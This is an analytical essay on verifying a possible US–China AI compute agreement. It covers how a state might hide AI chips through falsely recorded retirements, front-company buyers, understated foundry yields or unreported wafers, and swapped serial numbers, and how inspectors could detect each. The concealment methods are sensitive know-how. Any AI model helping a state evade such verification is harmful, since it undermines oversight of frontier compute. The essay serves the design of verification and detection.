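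CNAS recommends that exporters notify the US government whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. It also wants chip designers to add software that lets owners prove their chips are not in China, and Congress to reward whistleblowers. ChinaTalk hopes that the US government already has a credible secret estimate of China's compute. Negotiators would need such an estimate before agreeing to an opening declaration, because without it they would have little basis for judging whether China's declared number of smuggled chips was plausible.

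## Working chips recorded as retired

In forced decommissioning, a government makes companies in its own country record working chips as scrapped and hand them over. This leaves no gap in the chip balance, and because the chips are already in the country, they don't have to be smuggled past customs.

The drawback is that the owners have to cooperate. Their managers, technicians and accountants would know that working machines had gone, and the government would have to rely on their silence for as long as the programme ran. It would probably have to compensate the owners too. In 2025, a new H100 cost about $31,000 as part of a server.

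### Why owners retire chips

Owners retire some chips because they break or get too old to be worth repairing, and others that still work to make room for newer ones. The cost of electricity alone is rarely enough reason to retire an H100. Including its share of the server and cooling, an H100 uses about 12,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs around $1,000 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. But many data centres can't get a bigger power connection. Nvidia's B200 does about 2.5 times the work of an H100 for less than 1.5 times the power, so an owner with a fixed supply may replace working H100s with B200s.

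A cheating state could use routine upgrades as cover, because an honest upgrade and a forced decommissioning look the same until the old chips leave the building. But an honest owner would normally sell the old chips or give them lighter work. If a company scrapped thousands of working chips while other buyers were waiting for new ones, inspectors would want to know why.

### How often chips fail

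Published figures mostly count interruptions to training, because engineers want to know how often a run will stop. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) recounts that Meta's 2024 Llama 3 run, still a common reference point, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a more recent job on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of them. Faults in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory were the most common cause, at 22.9%, while faults in its computing circuits caused 7.4%.

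IBM's failure rates look much higher. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month. The table converts all these figures to yearly rates, assuming eight GPUs per server and that IBM's percentages apply to individual chips.

| Fleet | Events counted | Events a year per 100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | Unexpected interruptions | 17 |
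| Job on 32,000 GPUs | All interruptions | 10 |
| Job on 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions from faults in the GPU or its memory | 3 |
| IBM | Hardware failures | 24–60 |

None of these figures is a retirement rate. A memory error can stop a program but leave the GPU usable without even a reset, according to *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting interrupted training runs. In 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures. Many of IBM's failures needed repair by the vendor, but a repaired chip goes back into use. There seem to be no good public figures for how many AI chips owners retire each year or how long they keep them.

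The normal failure rate also varies between chip models. *Leto* cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as the older A100s, perhaps because they carry more memory. When a new model comes out, nobody knows how often it should fail, and a state could blame a high number of reported failures on a bad batch.

The share of chips an owner retires each year also depends on the age of the fleet, so inspectors would need to know when the chips were bought before they could call any rate suspicious. If every chip lasted exactly five years, an owner who bought the same number each year would retire 20% of the fleet annually. An owner whose purchases doubled every year would retire only about 3%, because most of the fleet would be new.

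### What false retirements could yield

If owners retire 8% of a declared fleet of two million chips each year, they would remove 160,000 chips from the records annually. If a tenth of those reported retirements were false, the state would gain 16,000 chips a year.

Even the illustrative 8% would need some explanation. If GPU faults made 3% of the fleet unusable each year, they would account for about 60,000 retirements. Age and upgrades would have to account for the other 100,000.

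If all 16,000 chips were H100s, they could repeat GPT-4's training run in about 38 days. But retired chips tend to be old, and an A100 has roughly a third of the H100's peak rate, so 16,000 A100s would equal only about 5,000 H100e. Even with H100s, the state would need 31 years to collect the example fleet of 500,000, and by then the first ones would have worn out.

Random variation wouldn't hide a diversion of this size. If chips fail independently, the number retired from a fleet of two million at a steady 8% a year should vary by only about 400 from year to year. But nobody knows the true rate well enough to detect the false reports. Without them, the rate would be 7.2%, so inspectors would have to know the normal rate to within less than a percentage point. Small studies can't measure it that precisely. *From Detection to Recovery* followed 504 B200s for 55 days, and at 8% a year a cluster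 of that size would retire about six chips in that time.

### Before and after the opening declaration

False retirement can yield many more chips if the state has a larger fleet, particularly before anyone is counting the chips. If China had a tenth of the world's stock at the end of 2026, which is a guess, it would own about 6 million H100e. It could gain 500,000 H100e during 2028 by falsely retiring 8% of those chips. All of them would be at least a year old at the start of 2028, and some would be several years old, so their retirement would be believable. On these numbers, false retirements in the year before a deal could supply the whole covert programme in AI Futures Project's scenario.

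Inspectors who arrived afterwards would find a manufacturer's record of the sale and perhaps a recycler's certificate, but they couldn't inspect chips that had supposedly been melted down a year earlier. They could look for a sudden rise in retirements before the talks, ask whether the company bought replacements, compare its electricity bills before and after the reported retirements, and interview former staff. These checks might raise suspicions without confirming or dispelling them.

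Hamamoto (2026) explains in *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's guide to the Plan A scenario, that the scenario's first count of chips is incomplete because about 1% of compute sales can't be traced to a final location. Most of these chips were either decommissioned and scrapped, or smuggled by people who kept no customer records. Satellite images later lead inspectors to half of them, and both governments offer money and a legal amnesty for the rest. The offer wouldn't persuade a government that wanted the chips for itself, but one of its employees might accept it and report them.

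In the scenario Hamamoto describes, a full account means checking, within a year, the holdings of every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, about 2,800 H100e. Many scrap dealers and refurbishers would probably fall below that threshold, so inspectors would have to treat them separately if they handled retired chips.

An agreement could instead count every chip sold after a certain date as existing until someone produced its remains. That would be hard on owners who really had scrapped their chips and kept nothing. If governments announced the rule well before a deal, owners would at least know to keep dead chips, which take up little space.

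Inspectors are in a much stronger position after the opening declaration because they know which chips exist and where they are, cameras can monitor the doors, and a chip can't be scrapped without someone reporting it while it can still be examined.

### Checking that a retired chip is really gone

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) sketches a system in which every advanced AI chip has a unique identifier and owners may keep data-centre chips only at declared sites. Some of these sites would be for destroying chips. Inspectors would watch the destruction, and cameras would record what happened there while the inspectors were away.

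Baker's alternative is to make owners store chips for a set period before destroying them, so that they are broken or obsolete by the end. This would work better under Plan A than under MIRI's treaty, because old chips would stay useful for longer if the world stopped building better ones. States would then be tempted to use the stored chips if the agreement collapsed.

A shorter wait would still help, because it would let inspectors choose chips at random. Baker suggests this method for data centres, where inspectors would name some identifiers and the operator would have to produce those chips. Baker would also set a minimum time between receiving chips and shipping them out, so that an operator couldn't always claim the requested chips had just left. The same rules could apply to chips awaiting destruction. The table shows how likely inspectors would be to ask for at least one missing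 chip.

| Chips requested | If 10% of retirements are false | If 1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 96% | 26% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

So a state that faked a tenth of its retirements would be caught quickly. One that faked a hundredth, which is only 1,600 chips a year in the example, would probably be caught within a few hundred requests.

These odds assume that inspectors can tell the right chip from a substitute. The Supermicro defendants allegedly moved serial numbers onto replicas, and a state could similarly move the serial numbers of working chips onto broken ones. Inspectors can't use test calculations to check a chip that is supposed to be dead, and they may not be able to confirm its identity electronically either.

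Inspectors would therefore have to mark chips before the chips stopped working. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites the tamper-evident seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses on containers of nuclear material. A similar seal could join a chip to its board, and inspectors would ask for an explanation if the seal were broken.

The vendor could provide a second record of chip failures. If a company sends failed chips back for repair or replacement, the vendor knows how many arrived and what was wrong with them. Nvidia's records would be useful for chips it had sold to China legally, but buyers of smuggled chips probably can't return them under warranty. Huawei's records would be a less independent check, because Huawei answers to the same government as the chips' owner.

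Servers also keep fault logs. The cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* recorded numbered error codes from the GPU's driver, the software that controls it, and a chip that wore out gradually might produce a series of these codes. But the owner could edit the logs, and a chip replaced during an upgrade needn't have had a fault.

Failure rates would be most useful to inspectors when compared across countries. If the same model failed twice as often in Chinese data centres as in American ones, heat or heavier use might explain it, but inspectors would know where to ask for more samples. They could not make this comparison for chips used only in China.

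Better hardware might make it less important to shred retired chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor attached to each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They think one version could be designed and tested in under two years and fitted to existing chips. An agreement could then require that this processor permanently disable the chip at retirement, provided the processor could withstand tampering by a state's engineers.

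### What the missile treaties did

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem when they agreed to destroy missiles. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a whole class of them, and the two sides eliminated over 2,600, according to a US intelligence chief whom Baker quotes. Baker found no known major failure in the inspection systems for this treaty or for START and New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons.

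The destruction of missiles and bombers is much easier to verify than the destruction of chips, because missiles and bombers are large. Under START, the Americans cut up B-52 bombers and left the pieces in the open for satellites to photograph, but a satellite can't identify a shredded chip. There would also be far more chips to destroy. In the example, 160,000 chips a year would fill 20,000 servers, or about 55 servers a day. A few sites with cameras could probably handle that, since one machine can shred many chips at once, but checking the chips' identities would take longer.

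The parties would also have to agree on what counts as destruction. In 2001 Russia disputed whether the United States had destroyed enough of the stages of one type of missile. The INF Treaty let each side remove the nuclear warhead and guidance system before it destroyed a missile. A similar rule would work badly for AI servers, because a state could remove the accelerators and keep them before crushing the server.

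Inspections can also be interrupted, as when the United States and Russia suspended them under New START during the COVID-19 pandemic, although the IAEA kept working. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, and Astral Codex Ten notes that it expired in 2026. Chips would keep failing during an interruption, so owners would need to keep the failed ones under seal until inspectors returned.

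States known to have cheated have mostly avoided using stocks that inspectors were watching. Russia broke the INF Treaty by developing a new missile, and the United States accused it about five years after development began. In the nuclear cases Baker reviewed, nobody was known to have diverted a significant quantity of material from a declared site under IAEA safeguards, but inspectors repeatedly missed undeclared sites. A state planning a covert AI programme would have similar reasons to fake chip retirements before inspections began.

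### No known case

Nobody has publicly documented a government hiding working AI chips by recording them as scrapped. The diversion that Epoch AI documented was smuggling, and Megaspeed's missing chips are also suspected to have been smuggled. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that false retirement is impractical, because without an agreement no government has had a declared stock to remove chips from, and few people have looked for cases.

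Cloud companies could supply much of the missing evidence by publishing how many chips they retire, by model and age, and how many of those still work. An independent auditor could then take 1,000 identifiers from one company's list of scrapped chips and try to trace each chip to a buyer or a shredder. If the auditor could not trace 200 of them at an honest company, a dishonest government could expect its own missing chips to be blamed on poor record-keeping.

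## False sales and production records

A state that reports a working chip as scrapped still has to account for a chip that monitors know about. It could avoid this by naming a false buyer or by hiding the chip's existence from monitors.

### The chip balance

Even a small gap in the chip balance can matter. Suppose factories have made 20 million AI chips, owners have retired 600,000 and inspectors have found 19 million. That leaves 400,000 unexplained, or 2% of production. If they were all B200s, they would equal about a million H100e, twice the example fleet. A government could hide the same chips without leaving a gap by keeping them out of the production figure.

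| | True production figure | Production understated by 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | 20,000,000 | 19,600,000 |
| Retired | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Located | 19,000,000 | 19,000,000 |
| Unexplained | 400,000 | 0 |

If the records show more chips produced than inspectors can account for, the inspectors know how many to look for. A false production figure makes the accounts balance, so nobody has a reason to search. Totals can also balance by accident, when one factory overcounts by as much as another undercounts, so monitors would want lists of serial numbers that they could match one by one.

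### Where the numbers would come from

A foundry prints many copies of a processor on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cuts it into pieces called dies. Some of the dies don't work. A packaging plant then joins one or more good dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Monitors with access to the factories could therefore calculate how many chips to expect:

finished chips = wafers × dies per wafer × share of dies that work × share that survive packaging ÷ dies per chip

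Deliveries of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) provide a second way to estimate the number of chips produced. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 13 million stacks of HBM are enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips, or about eight stacks each. If a memory maker had delivered eight million stacks, they would be enough for at most a million 910Cs.

Further along the supply chain, monitors could use designers' sales ledgers, customs records and owners' declarations. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to enter monitoring through declarations owners make when an agreement starts. If sellers and owners report separately, both would have to lie to hide a sale.

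All these counts need the same cut-off date. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server builder, and the chips may not be running until weeks or months later. Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of the computing power owned by CoreWeave, a large American cloud company, was not yet deployed at the end of 2025. An opening declaration would need a separate entry for chips in warehouses, in transit and in unfinished servers. Otherwise a seller could say a shipment had left while the buyer said it hadn't arrived.

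### How far public tracing has got

Researchers without access to any of these ledgers have already linked most of the world's AI compute to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten, citing Epoch AI, report that 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips have been linked this way. These figures probably count H100 equivalents, not physical chips, because Epoch AI's H100-equivalent estimates for the five largest owners plus CoreWeave and xAI also add up to 15.7 million.

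Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies on company disclosures and outside analysts' estimates; nobody followed these chips from factory to data centre. For example, Nvidia says that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, and analysts estimate each one's share. Epoch AI then converts that spending into numbers of chips. The biggest buyers seem to pay 5–10% less than others, so Epoch AI raises its estimates of their chips by 3–6%. That adjustment alone is larger than the 2% error in the chip balance above.

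A buyer's electricity capacity provides a useful check on how many chips it claims to have. CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts of capacity in 2024, or 1,472 watts per GPU. Epoch AI had separately calculated 1,454 watts from the specifications of an H100 server, a difference of about 1%. The check was less precise for the mix of old and new chips that CoreWeave had deployed by the end of 2025, for which two methods gave estimates of 734,000 and 781,000 H100e. The check can show that a buyer's claims are roughly right, but a few per cent of a large fleet could still be missing.

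The other 4.5 million H100e are not a hidden stock. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of them to Chinese companies as a group, because they are Huawei chips or foreign chips that China obtained through official channels. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller cloud companies, businesses, research laboratories and projects backed by governments outside the United States. Tesla, for instance, has disclosed about 120,000 H100e. Many of these owners would presumably declare their chips if an agreement required it.

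Some of the 3.36 million are probably already in China, since Epoch AI's Chinese total leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI assumes that smugglers did not get chips from the largest American owners, so most of its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e would have to come from this mixed group. That estimate is about a fifth of the group's total.

Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the 4.5 million and leave around a million unaccounted for. They treat that remaining million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit depends on the accuracy of the production total and the ownership estimates. If the estimate of the large owners' combined share were one percentage point too high, another 200,000 H100e would have no known owner. Chips that a factory never reported would be missing from the 20.2 million total.

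Public tracing has therefore identified who owns about 78% of the total, but not where it is located. The customer records that Plan A relies on to reach 98.5% would surely help, but they can name the wrong customer.

### Sales to a false buyer

In the smuggling cases, front companies gave sellers false names to obtain finished servers. Huawei allegedly did the same earlier in the supply chain to get TSMC to make the dies for its AI chips.

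The United States put Huawei on its trade blacklist in 2019 and cut it off from chips made with American technology in 2020 (Fortune, 2024). TSMC says it stopped all shipments to Huawei that September. According to TechSpot, Huawei then reportedly gave its designs to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which presented them as its own when ordering the dies from TSMC.

Patel and colleagues estimate that more than 2.9 million of these dies reached Huawei. Each 910C needs two, so this would be enough for about 1.4 million chips before packaging losses. Epoch AI's figures imply that a 910C equals roughly 0.8 H100e, so the whole supply would come to about 1.1 million H100e. That is well above the median estimate for all the Nvidia chips smuggled into China through 2025, and more than twice the example fleet.

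The scheme came to light in autumn 2024, when the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and in November the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending Chinese customers advanced chips that could be used for AI.

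Sophgo denies any connection with Huawei and says it gave TSMC evidence of this, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. But *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025) reports that two people familiar with the American investigation told Reuters that the chip TSMC made for Sophgo matched the one in Huawei's 910B. They also said TSMC might be fined $1 billion or more. The maximum fine is twice the value of the transactions, so a fine of that size would imply at least $500 million of sales.

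TSMC can't tell from a design who first drew it or who will use the chip (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*). But it could have questioned why a little-known company linked to a maker of bitcoin-mining equipment was ordering a die with tens of billions of transistors, which would have been very expensive to develop. TSMC has since become more careful, and dropped a Singapore customer, PowerAIR, after an internal investigation in 2025.

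TSMC presumably knew how many dies it had made, so a count at the factory gate would have been correct, but the customer's name would have been wrong. Monitors could have asked Sophgo to show them the products that contained its dies, and Sophgo would have had difficulty presenting 2.9 million dies for inspection. A register that began with finished AI chips would have missed the dies, because Huawei could have packaged them in China and never reported the finished chips.

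Monitors could check a reported sale of finished chips by asking the supposed buyer for electricity records. At CoreWeave's figure of 1,472 watts per chip, 100,000 H100s need about 147 megawatts. A company that claimed to own that many but had only a 10-megawatt connection would have to explain where the rest were. It could claim to be storing them, but few honest buyers would leave billions of dollars of chips idle for long.

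### Sales left out before an agreement

A seller can also leave a sale out of its records before an agreement starts. Leaving out 100,000 H100s at $31,000 each would mean hiding about $3.1 billion of revenue, or disguising it as payment for something else. A listed company's auditors might well notice that, but they might miss a smaller omission, particularly if the government paid through a state-owned firm and the seller booked the money as research funding.

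The chip designer's suppliers would still have their own records. If TSMC had delivered two million dies and the designer's ledger accounted for only 1.8 million, monitors could ask to see the other 200,000. The designer could say it had scrapped them, so an agreement might have to require companies to keep rejected dies, much as it could require owners to keep dead chips.

Auditors would also have to count the unfinished chips, including wafers and dies, inside the factories on the first day. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months to get from a bare wafer to a finished processor, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. At Epoch AI's estimated output for 2026, eight months of production is about a million chips, or nearly 590,000 H100e. An opening declaration that covered only finished chips could therefore miss more than the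 whole example fleet, and the government could finish those chips afterwards.

### Factories under the state's own control

Domestically made chips are the hardest to count, because the factory, its suppliers and its buyers may all answer to the government that wants to cheat. A Huawei chip can be sold in China without appearing in a foreign company's records or passing through foreign customs. These chips are also becoming more important. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI compute, at least on rated speed.

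Outside estimates of Huawei's production differ widely. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites people who told Bloomberg that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies it made around 300,000 in 2025, but Patel and colleagues put the figure at 653,000.

| Source | Ascend chips in 2025 | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
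| IEEE ComSoc, citing Bloomberg | about 300,000 (910C only) | 600,000 (910C only) |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 if Huawei had only Chinese HBM |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The 2026 figures differ largely because of memory. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that Huawei would run out of foreign HBM and could not make even a million chips in 2026 without more of it. Huawei then released the Ascend 950PR, which Epoch AI thinks uses a slower and more plentiful kind of memory. Epoch AI expects this model to make up half of Huawei's 2026 output, or 750,000 chips. Monitors who calculated production from HBM alone would miss all of them. They would need to know which components each new model uses before relying on any component count.

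Huawei's chips are much weaker than Nvidia's, so its 1.5 million chips equal about 880,000 H100e. If the government hid a tenth of them, it would gain 88,000 H100e in a year, and at that rate would need nearly six years to build the example fleet. Epoch AI expects output using only Chinese HBM to be just under a million H100e in 2028. So even if Huawei hid every chip it made with Chinese HBM in the year before a deal, it couldn't supply the 1.5 million H100e in Plan A's median estimate. Cambricon and other Chinese designers could add some, but most of the total would have to come from imports or older chips, for which foreign sellers may have records.

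This limit may not last. In an optimistic scenario for China's memory makers, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12–18 million H100e in 2030. A tenth of that would be 1.2–1.8 million H100e in one year. Domestic production might therefore be a much larger problem for an agreement that began in 2030 than for one that began in 2027.

### What would expose a false production figure

Supplies of foreign memory have been the best independent check on Huawei's chip production. Patel and colleagues say Samsung alone sent China 11.4 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), seven million of them in the month between when the United States announced restrictions in December 2024 and when they took effect. Samsung could give monitors its delivery records. But smugglers have also brought HBM into China attached to chips that don't work, so a search of customs data for memory would have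 missed those shipments.

This check is getting weaker. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 use foreign HBM, and that the stockpile of foreign memory will run out this year. After that, most of the memory will come from CXMT and other Chinese firms. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei has given few details about how it produces the memory it designed for the Ascend 950. Auditors would need to be inside the memory factories as well as the foundry.

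The most useful figure for a foundry to falsify is its yield, the share of dies that work. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of the size used in the Ascend 950, and each chip needs two. If SMIC, which makes most of these chips, used 5,000 wafers a month for the 950, it would produce about 8.4 million dies a year, including defective ones. Ignoring packaging losses, that is enough for 1.68 million chips at a 40% yield, or 2.1 million at 50%. A foundry that achieved 50% but reported 40% could therefore hide 420,000 chips a year, or about 210,000 H100e, while still accounting for every wafer.

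An auditor could test the claim by checking the yields of other products from the same production line. Defects are spread fairly evenly over a wafer, so yield falls exponentially as dies get larger. If a 400-square-millimetre AI die has a 40% yield, a phone chip a quarter of that size should have a yield of about 80%. If the AI die's true yield is 50%, the phone chip's should be about 84%. The difference is small but measurable over thousands of wafers. Auditors could also retest a random sample of the dies the factory rejected.

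The factory could instead leave whole wafers out of its records. At a 50% yield, 1,000 unreported wafers a month would also produce 420,000 chips a year. Those wafers would be less than 2% of the advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have in 2026. The government would have to find memory for the extra chips. If it could, inspectors would need to watch nearly all of the foundry's output, including wafers that SMIC said were for phones.

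The number of chipmaking machines limits how many wafers a factory can process, and most of the best machines come from abroad. Their makers could tell monitors what they had sold and, where they still service the machines, how heavily the factory uses them. But these records have gaps. In February 2026, the American toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay over $252 million for 56 unlawful re-exports of equipment to SMIC (Fenwick, *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC*, 2026). Monitors who counted machines from export licences would have missed this equipment. The US House Select Committee on the CCP found that weak checks after a sale help Chinese factories keep restricted tools running.

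Huawei is building its own factories through a network of shell companies, according to Patel and colleagues. They estimate that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing two years earlier. Koopmanschap and Barten think factories for frontier AI chips are currently too large and complex to build in secret. That seems right, but a known factory could make AI chips while its nominal owner claimed it made something else.

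Buyers' records would also help expose false production figures. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, about half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. If a few large customers could show monitors more chips than Huawei said it had sold, the production figure would be false. A covert programme would also compete with those customers for supply. Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60%, citing tight supplies, so a buyer whose order was repeatedly delayed might wonder who was getting the chips.

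Serial numbers could provide another estimate of how many chips were made. In the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks. If Huawei numbered its chips in order from one, and the highest number in a random sample of 100 were 1,485,000, the best estimate of the total would be about 1.5 million. A government could defeat this method by numbering chips at random or giving the secret ones a separate series, but it would have to plan this before production started.

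### What nuclear inspectors did with old records

Nuclear inspectors have had to check states' initial declarations for decades. Most states have promised not to build nuclear weapons and must declare how much nuclear material they hold and where. Inspectors then visit the declared sites and measure the material. The early system concentrated on declared sites, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite it. Baker describes how this led governments to strengthen inspections, including by making it politically easier to investigate suspected undeclared sites.

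It was harder to check what a state had produced before inspectors arrived. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Inspectors reviewed years of operating records from its enrichment plant, interviewed staff and compared the uranium the plant should have produced with the amount South Africa declared. They found no sign that the declaration was incomplete, though they could not reconstruct the past exactly.

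North Korea was less cooperative. In 1992 it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but the inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times. The inspectors asked to visit two sites that they thought held waste from the separation. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. The inspectors had good evidence of a false declaration but could not establish how much plutonium was missing.

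Auditors could use a chip factory's logs as inspectors used South Africa's plant records. They could compare several years of records on wafers, chemicals, electricity and test results, which would be hard to alter consistently. But they would have no equivalent of the North Korean samples. Plutonium and its waste carry physical evidence of when and how a reactor produced them, but auditors could learn little from a finished chip about how many others the factory made. If a state destroyed the logs, auditors would have to rely on suppliers, buyers and former staff.

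In other ways, chips are easier to account for than nuclear material. Some nuclear material is always stuck in pipes or lost in processing, so a plant's accounts don't balance exactly even when nothing has been diverted. Chips have serial numbers, and inspectors can count them without measurement error. An old gap in chip records may also matter less, because chips wear out and newer ones outperform them, while plutonium stays usable in weapons for a very long time.

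Baker recommends starting with a limited system, because all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. Foundries, memory makers and chip designers could begin depositing serial numbers and production totals with an independent body well before any agreement. China might refuse to take part, and records from its factories are the ones most needed. But if it joined in 2027 and decided to cheat a year later, its false figures would have to be consistent with those it had already handed over.

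## Whether hidden chips can be found

If a government has falsified its records well, the chip balance will show no discrepancy for inspectors to follow up, and they will have to search for the physical chips. Half a million chips need buildings, several hundred megawatts of electricity, cooling and staff, any of which could lead inspectors to them.

### When monitors would need to search

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that monitors must watch any group of chips large enough to break the agreement. This gives monitors three jobs: stopping violations at declared sites, making sure every new chip goes to a declared site, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. For each job, Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a site can be before the available methods stop working.

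They expect the first two jobs to stay manageable even when small sites matter, because monitors can deal with known chips one at a time. In the worst case, monitors could cut the power to a declared site. Finding undeclared chips gets much harder as sites shrink, because small sites look like ordinary buildings, and there are many more of those to rule out. Even so, the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared concentrate on declared sites.

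Searching matters most when an agreement begins. If every new chip after that goes to a declared site, the hidden stock can't grow, and monitors have to find only the chips that existed on the first day, though that could still take years. The hidden stock will stop growing only if the factory controls work, because false retirements or unreported wafers would keep adding to it.

### Looking from above

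Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to catalogue large data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, these sites hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 3 million H100 equivalents. Most of the rest are presumably in uncatalogued commercial data centres, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. Researchers have traced a far larger share of chips to an owner than to a site. Governments with customer records and their own satellites should be able to locate more than 15%.

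Satellite analysts recognise a data centre mainly by its cooling equipment. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands outside or on the roof. The table shows how this clue disappears as sites get smaller.

| Size of site | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
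| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100e needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building is suspicious. A site with 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

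The limit of 10 megawatts comes from a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the test and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

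Because the limit depends on heat, more efficient chips let a state hide more computing power in the same building. Ten megawatts can run about 7,000 H100s, or enough B200s to match roughly 12,000 H100s.

These limits also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten think that monitors couldn't rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. 100,000 H100s would give off about 140 megawatts of heat, which has to leave the site even if the building is underground. An infrared camera on a satellite might detect that heat, but factories and power stations also give off heat, so a site next to one would be harder to pick out.

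Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites and can photograph a building from the side, but a government can close its airspace to them. It can't easily keep satellites away. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that arms treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START explicitly allowed each side to monitor the other with its own technical means, such as satellites, and banned interference with that monitoring. A similar clause in an AI agreement could make it a violation to disguise a data centre's cooling equipment.

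### Electricity, equipment and money

Data centres also draw about the same power all day, while most shops and offices use much less at night. But cold stores, some factories and cryptocurrency mines have steady demand too. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency-mining sites, some with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A state could claim that a secret data centre was one of these facilities, and inspectors would have to go inside to check.

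Large data centres are few enough to check individually. A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten puts the number above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, though it probably missed many in China. Between 10,000 and 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts. A 0.1-megawatt data centre uses no more electricity than many ordinary businesses, of which there are millions.

Inspectors would need the electricity company's records, and a cheating government may control the company. They could compare the output of power stations with the amount that customers supposedly used. But China uses over 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of more than 1,100 gigawatts. The example fleet's 700 megawatts would be about 0.06% of that, far less than normal losses in power lines. A secret site could also have its own generators.

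Monitors might narrow the search by looking at orders for large chillers, transformers and backup generators. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts, so a small company that bought several would have to explain why. Foreign suppliers could report such orders, but domestic suppliers might not. The state could also place the orders through a steelworks or a power company that regularly buys the same equipment.

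Payments leave records too. At the 2025 price of $31,000 each, 500,000 H100s would cost about $15.5 billion, and running them for a year would use roughly $490 million of electricity. Scher suggests using financial intelligence to look for chip rentals and hiring. This works best when money crosses a border, as the transfers from China to Hao Global did. If a government took chips from its own companies by false retirement and paid those companies through state banks, foreign investigators would see much less.

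### People who know

A covert programme also needs people who can train large models. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, few enough for an intelligence agency to notice when several leading ones change jobs or stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, and guessed that the two governments were working on a bomb.

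A state could make this harder by leaving its best researchers in their public jobs and having them work on the covert programme part-time. It may also need fewer researchers. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement starts. The state can copy these systems for the covert programme without taking them off public work, so inspectors would have no departures to notice.

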